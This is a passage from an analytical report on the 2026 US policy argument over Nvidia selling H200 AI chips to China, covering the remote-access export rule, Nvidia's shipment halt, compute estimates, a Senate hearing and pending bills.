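Reports disagreed about when the rule took effect. ABC News wrote on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately, while Inquisitr wrote that it would take effect in 90 days. Morrison Foerster gives the date as 19 November, when the rule was published in the Federal Register. The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese or other covered companies. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day grace period,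 until 19 December.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion might therefore have to defend what it did before November, even if it has a new licence.

### Little direct change for the H200

An H200 sold to Tencent already needed a US export licence, wherever in China Tencent planned to put it. The November rule did not replace the January policy under which BIS reviews applications for these licences, and nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that it cancelled existing ones.

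The same is broadly true of the chips in Hong Kong. BIS aimed the rule at data centres "in third countries", and American law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Read literally, the new control also covers a large Tencent data centre in Hong Kong, because it applies worldwide and Tencent is Chinese, but a licence for Tencent to use H200s there would presumably satisfy it. The difficult case is a Chinese cloud company in Hong Kong that wants to rent its H200s to customers it did not name in its licence application, which was already difficult under the January rule.

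The indirect effects could be larger. A Chinese company that loses its rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia will have to replace them, and the H200 is the best Nvidia chip it might be able to buy legally. So the rule probably increased Chinese demand for the H200 just after Nvidia had stopped supplying it.

The five-country requirement also makes the Hong Kong stockpile harder to sell elsewhere. Singapore and Malaysia would be natural destinations because they are close and have many data centres, but Nvidia would now need a licence to send H200s to most buyers there other than American companies.

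### What Kress said

AsiaOne quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia's outlook included no licensed Hopper products and that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had left China out of its earlier outlooks while continuing to sell there, so only the halt in shipments was new.

Kress described what Nvidia was doing at the time and made no promise about the future, so her statement was narrower than some of the headlines. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, says in its title that Nvidia will no longer sell H200s to China. Kress's statement also did not cover the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies had ordered, which are not Hopper products.

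She did not say when the shipments had stopped, either. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so the halt could have come late in that quarter or at any time in the following three weeks. If it came before 12 November, Huang's resignation did not cause it.

It is also unclear whether "shipping to China" includes deliveries from Hong Kong. Nvidia could in theory stop sending H200s from the United States and still supply mainland buyers from Hong Kong, but a listener would probably have taken Kress to mean that the trade had ended.

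### Beijing's refusal as a reason to stop

Beijing's import limits gave Nvidia a good commercial reason to stop. Sales in the October quarter were somewhere between 48,000 and 96,000 chips. At that rate, the Hong Kong stockpile would last between a year and a half and three years. Nvidia would have to pay the tariff on every further chip and then store it in a warehouse with the others.

Beijing's policy alone does not easily explain a complete stop, because Beijing had been refusing large imports since the summer and Nvidia had kept selling. For the policy to explain it, either Beijing must have become stricter in the autumn or the companies must have used up their approvals, and neither is known to have happened. The explanation works better if Kress was speaking only of new shipments from the United States. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending in January 2027 may settle this, since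 further sales from Hong Kong would produce revenue.

### Pressure in Washington

Nvidia had other reasons to avoid the trade in mid-November. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule by saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The H200 was no longer one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Moolenaar was probably still uncomfortable with selling it to China. Senators had proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips and require the Commerce Department to track where chips went.

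On the day Kress spoke, Nvidia announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls, according to ServerNews. Harvey Jones, the committee's newly appointed first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark is the closest the company has come to explaining the halt, but it could refer to Beijing's restrictions as easily as to Washington's.

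There is no sign that the administration ordered the halt. Trump left for Asia on 16 November expecting to meet Xi, and said that day that relations with China were very good. The H200 sale was Trump's own policy, so Nvidia had no obvious reason to abandon it that week if it wanted to please the White House. Congress and the investigation of Megaspeed are more likely sources of pressure. Lawmakers or investigators would have responded to every legal shipment to China with questions about the illegal ones.

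### The change of chief executive

AsiaOne notes that Huang had lobbied for months to get the H200 sale approved. Kress announced the halt five days after Huang left, so the new leadership may have dropped a project that the old leadership had cared about.

The timing is the main evidence for this. Kress had been finance chief throughout the H200 programme and had warned in August that its sales earned less than Nvidia's average margin, so she may well have been less attached to it. But she was speaking on a scheduled results call, where investors were bound to ask about China. The call may only have been the first convenient moment to disclose a decision made under Huang.

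If the resignation had been the only reason for the halt, Nvidia might have resumed shipping after Huang returned on 23 November. By early December it had not announced that it would. This is only weak evidence of other reasons, because less than two weeks is a short time to reverse a public statement, particularly for a chief executive who had to testify at a Senate hearing on 3 December.

The most likely explanation for the halt is that Beijing's limits had kept the trade so small that Nvidia could give it up with little loss when it became politically awkward in Washington.

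### The position in early December

Nvidia had not said whether it would resume shipments. The American licences appeared to remain valid. BIS had announced no revocation, and headlines after the call still referred to American approval, as in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). BIS licences normally last four years, though the agency can set a shorter term. The trade could therefore probably restart without a new American decision if Beijing admitted more chips and Nvidia wanted to sell them.

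Kress spoke only for Nvidia, so her statement did not affect AMD's licences to sell comparable chips to Chinese companies.

The last known count of the Hong Kong stockpile was still Reuters' early November figure of about 600,000. Nvidia had not said what it would do with any chips it owned there.

Beijing had made no known public response to the halt, which fits its public silence about the H200 throughout the year. The halt spared Chinese officials from having to refuse further large shipments, but it also threatened the small batches they had been willing to let in for training. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details.

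## The American argument over selling the H200 to China, December 2025 to December 2026

On 3 December 2025, five days before Trump announced the H200 sale, Jensen Huang met with the president and then with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). The committee's Democrats did not attend. One senator said that Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on selling technology to China (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). On 3 December 2026, Huang appeared in public before members of both parties on the same committee.

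Both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagreed about whether selling China an older chip would protect that lead or shrink it.

### The case for selling

Huang's main argument, in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, is that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him comparing this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States made the same mistake.

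The argument is that a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and Huawei will spend the income on better ones. The company's engineers would also switch from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN. Once the chips and software were good enough, Huawei could sell them together in countries that now buy American technology. Huang thinks this has already begun. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he describes Huawei as "flourishing in our absence" and says it is exporting its technology.

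Huang can therefore accept that H200s would improve Chinese AI models and still favour selling them, if he thinks a worldwide Huawei business would harm the United States more in the long run. He also cites Nvidia's lost income. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said export restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

The Trump administration makes a narrower case, that Nvidia would sell a chip well behind its best, in limited numbers, to buyers the government had approved, and that the government would collect a 25% tariff. Even a critical analysis, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this some support. It points out that American purchases of the H200 have levelled off, so an export limit based on them will hardly grow, while American computing power has roughly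 tripled each year. If both trends continue, a shipment equal to 10% of American computing power today would equal about 1% in two years. CNAS thinks this would reduce the harm from the sales but not remove it.

### The case against

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a policy statement on 27 July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. The reasoning is that China can get the other things AI needs more easily. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that chips are the most important input for advanced AI and that export controls are the only American policy that can slow China's progress.

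The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, explains that more chips also lead to better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training its public models or running them for customers. A Chinese developer with extra H200s could therefore try more ideas, even if it never trained a record-sized model.

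Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, puts more weight on military use. According to *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales* (Stan, 2026), she said in June 2026 that Nvidia's chips were reaching China's military. She had invited Huang to testify, but he declined and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters. Warren can't have been describing many licensed H200s, because hardly any had shipped by then.

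Researchers worry more broadly that a military laboratory could rent H200s from a licensed cloud company, or use a model that a private company had trained on them. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that scholars have documented dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS cites a study of organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three quarters of them were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. An exporter that confirms its customer is a civilian company therefore still knows little about who will use the results.

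A ban would not fully prevent this either, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the Chinese military can use the models whatever chips DeepSeek trained them on. Without H200s, those models might be weaker or arrive later. Much of the military argument therefore depends on the argument about computing power.

Critics also worried about supply for American buyers. CNAS notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive had said capacity for advanced chips was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its whole output for 2026. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, containing some 85 million gigabytes of that memory, and few if any were known to be running. Nvidia had made some of those chips before the sale began, but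 it had also restarted production in March. For the newer chips, at least, the critics seem to have been right that the Chinese trade used up parts others could have used.

Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

### How much computing power the sales could have added

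CNAS's estimate is the easiest to check because it gives its method. It first works out how many chips the January rule would allow. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and CNAS takes 2 million of them to be H200s. It adds AMD's MI325X chips, with computing power equal to 97,000 H200s. It then assumes that American customers bought 85% of the total, based on the American share of computing power outside China. The rule allows exports of half that amount:

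0.5 × 0.85 × 2,097,000 ≈ 890,000 H200s

CNAS compares this with what Chinese factories might make in 2026. SemiAnalysis had forecast 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Bloomberg had reported a forecast of 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D, which CNAS assumes would match the H100. CNAS converts both forecasts into H200s using TPP and averages them to get 390,000. By this estimate, the rule would have let China buy about 2.3 times as much computing power as it could make that year.

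The average hides a wide disagreement. With the 910C's TPP of about 12,500, SemiAnalysis's forecast equals some 237,000 H200s and Bloomberg's about 573,000.

Other researchers reached similar or larger figures. IAPS says that exports at the limit would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most 356,000 H200s, so IAPS is probably counting only the chips China would add in 2026. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips, about four times China's own output, which implies a baseline of around 250,000.

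An earlier Institute for Progress report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China if it exported no chips, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if it allowed unrestricted H200 sales. It came out on 7 December 2025, before Washington had announced any limit on how many chips could be sold.

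The table repeats the CNAS comparison using the quantities that Washington licensed and Nvidia sold. The 20,000 chips are the ones ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August. The 132,000 figure is an upper limit based on two quarters of Nvidia's licensed sales, at $25,000 per chip. The last row replaces CNAS's baseline with Epoch AI's later estimate, which covers only Huawei but includes its new 950 chips. Each percentage compares the H200s with China's own output for 2026.

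| Source of the baseline | China's output, in H200s | Allowed by the rule (890,000) | Licensed by May (579,868) | Sold by 25 October, at most (132,000) | Reported by August (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 250,000 | 356% | 232% | 53% | 8% |
| CNAS | 390,000 | 228% | 149% | 34% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | 101% | 66% | 15% | 2% |

Against CNAS's baseline, the sales added between 5% and 34% to China's output, compared with the 228% the rule would have allowed. If Khan and colleagues used a similar baseline, the lower of their two figures for the American lead would have shrunk from 21 times to between 16 and 20 times. The choice of baseline matters almost as much as the number of chips. By autumn, Huawei's 2026 output looked much larger than it had in January, which makes any given shipment less important.

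IAPS also estimated that 280,000 H200s would have let DeepSeek match Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to the American developer xAI, as it stood in March 2026. It estimated that 100,000 could in theory have let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. The May licences capped each buyer at 75,000 chips, which was too few for either.

By May, BIS had approved 300,000 AMD chips for China, far more than its own limit would allow according to CNAS's figures. The 97,000 H200s' worth of AMD chips sold worldwide equals about 74,000 MI325Xs, because each is roughly a third more powerful than an H200. Half of the American share would be about 31,000. Either AMD had sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than Epoch AI estimated, or BIS had approved many more than its rule would let AMD ship. CNAS had warned in January that the rule was only a statement of current policy and that the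 administration could approve exports above the limit. The H200 approvals were well below CNAS's figure of 850,000 for that chip.

### Would sales have kept China dependent on Nvidia?

Washington allowed the sale, but Beijing's restrictions still gave Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia, in its filing for the July quarter, blamed Chinese restrictions for leaving it unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered. Nvidia also recorded a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip for the half-year.

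Beijing's control over imports is a serious problem for the claim that American sales would keep China dependent. Beijing decided how many chips came in, and it reportedly admitted them for training, where Huawei was weakest, while steering inference towards Chinese suppliers. It could use Nvidia to cover a temporary shortage and drop it later. CNAS had suggested in January that Beijing's vague restrictions would preserve that option.

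Still, Beijing's behaviour supports one of Huang's premises. Officials who restrict a foreign chip to protect local chipmakers presumably believe that unrestricted sales would hurt those chipmakers. An American ban would have given Huawei the same protection without political difficulty for Beijing. Without a ban, Chinese officials had to refuse chips that their own largest technology companies wanted.

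Huawei was also far from repeating its success in 5G. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, which is more than Epoch AI expected, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. If Huawei doubled production to four million in 2027, the figure would fall to 2%, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. Extra customers would not quickly relieve Huawei's shortages of factory capacity and memory, but over several years the income from a protected market could help pay for both. Huang's warning is therefore more convincing for the 2030s than for 2026.

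The software part of the argument has a similar weakness. The less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered from Nvidia also run CUDA. If Nvidia delivers even a modest part of those orders, many Chinese engineers will keep using CUDA whether or not they can buy an H200.

### Did China need the chips?

Rising H200 prices on the mainland and the large orders for weaker cards suggest that China was short of chips. Huang told Fox Business that China already had "all the chips they need", in which case refusing to sell the H200 would achieve little. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the $50 billion he thought Chinese customers might spend.

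Chinese commentators admitted the shortage as well. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a "buy" camp that wanted the best available foreign chips so that Chinese AI would not fall further behind. It cites the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, which reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to heavy training.

The demand supports the critics' view that computing power was scarce in China. It doesn't prove all of their case, because a high price shows that buyers value the chip but gives little indication of whether they will use it to overtake American developers or to run video recommendations.

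The critics also overestimated how many chips China would get. IAPS expected Nvidia to sell hundreds of thousands, and most published calculations started from the largest number the rule allowed. But Beijing did most to keep the number down, and it could change its mind, so an American policy that was harmless only because China declined the chips would be a weak safeguard. If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong, they would equal 154% of China's 2026 output on CNAS's baseline, though much less on Epoch AI's.

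Opposition to the sale crossed party lines. David Feith, a former senior director at the National Security Council, defended export controls in his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). At the December hearing, a Republican made one of the sharpest attacks on licensed sales.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

The hearing dealt mainly with chips that smugglers and intermediaries had diverted to China without a licence. Huang acknowledged that this was happening. Licensed sales came up when Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he supported selling chips to a country he considered a security threat. Huang answered that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang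 hearing*).

Huang had been more cautious in writing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he did not mention the H200 and left export policy to the government. He set out three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models matter for American innovation. The first is a reason to sell to China, and the second is compatible with the H200 sale because the January rule limits China to half of what American customers have bought. Huang also wrote that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

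In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott had just described smuggling and remote access, so it is unclear whether he would also block licensed H200s.

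Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that the final users were not his customers and that identifying them was a real problem. He was not discussing the H200, but his answer bears on the licence conditions because BIS's rule requires exporters to list the intended cloud customers of Chinese buyers. If Nvidia struggles to identify such users in friendly countries, it is unlikely to find it easier in China.

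The White House responded that America's most advanced chips had to go to American developers, not to "Chinese shell companies". That position is consistent with selling the H200, which is no longer among the most advanced chips, but it doesn't address Britt's objection to selling older chips.

Some lawmakers blamed the administration more than Nvidia. After Huang's closed-door interview on 1 December, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, faulted the administration for failing to vet H200 applications carefully and reject them (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell by May, though its published total doesn't show whether it refused the rest or was still considering them. Howard Lutnick may have to explain this to the Banking Committee, which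 authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had tried to block such sales before Trump announced this one. On 4 December 2025 Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who later questioned Lutnick, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. The limit at the time was the H20, so the bill would have blocked the H200.

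The GAIN AI Act, which Warren sponsored with the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill that month. BIS put a weaker version of this requirement in its January rule, which relies on exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over individual licences, somewhat as it has over arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in the week of 22 January 2026, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the British research institute BISI, overstates the bill's progress by reporting that it "passed" on 22 January and warning that lawmakers could now revoke licences at any time. BIS went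 on to license hundreds of thousands of H200s in the following months.

None of the three bills was known to have become law by early December 2026. Trump would probably veto a ban on a sale he had approved, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
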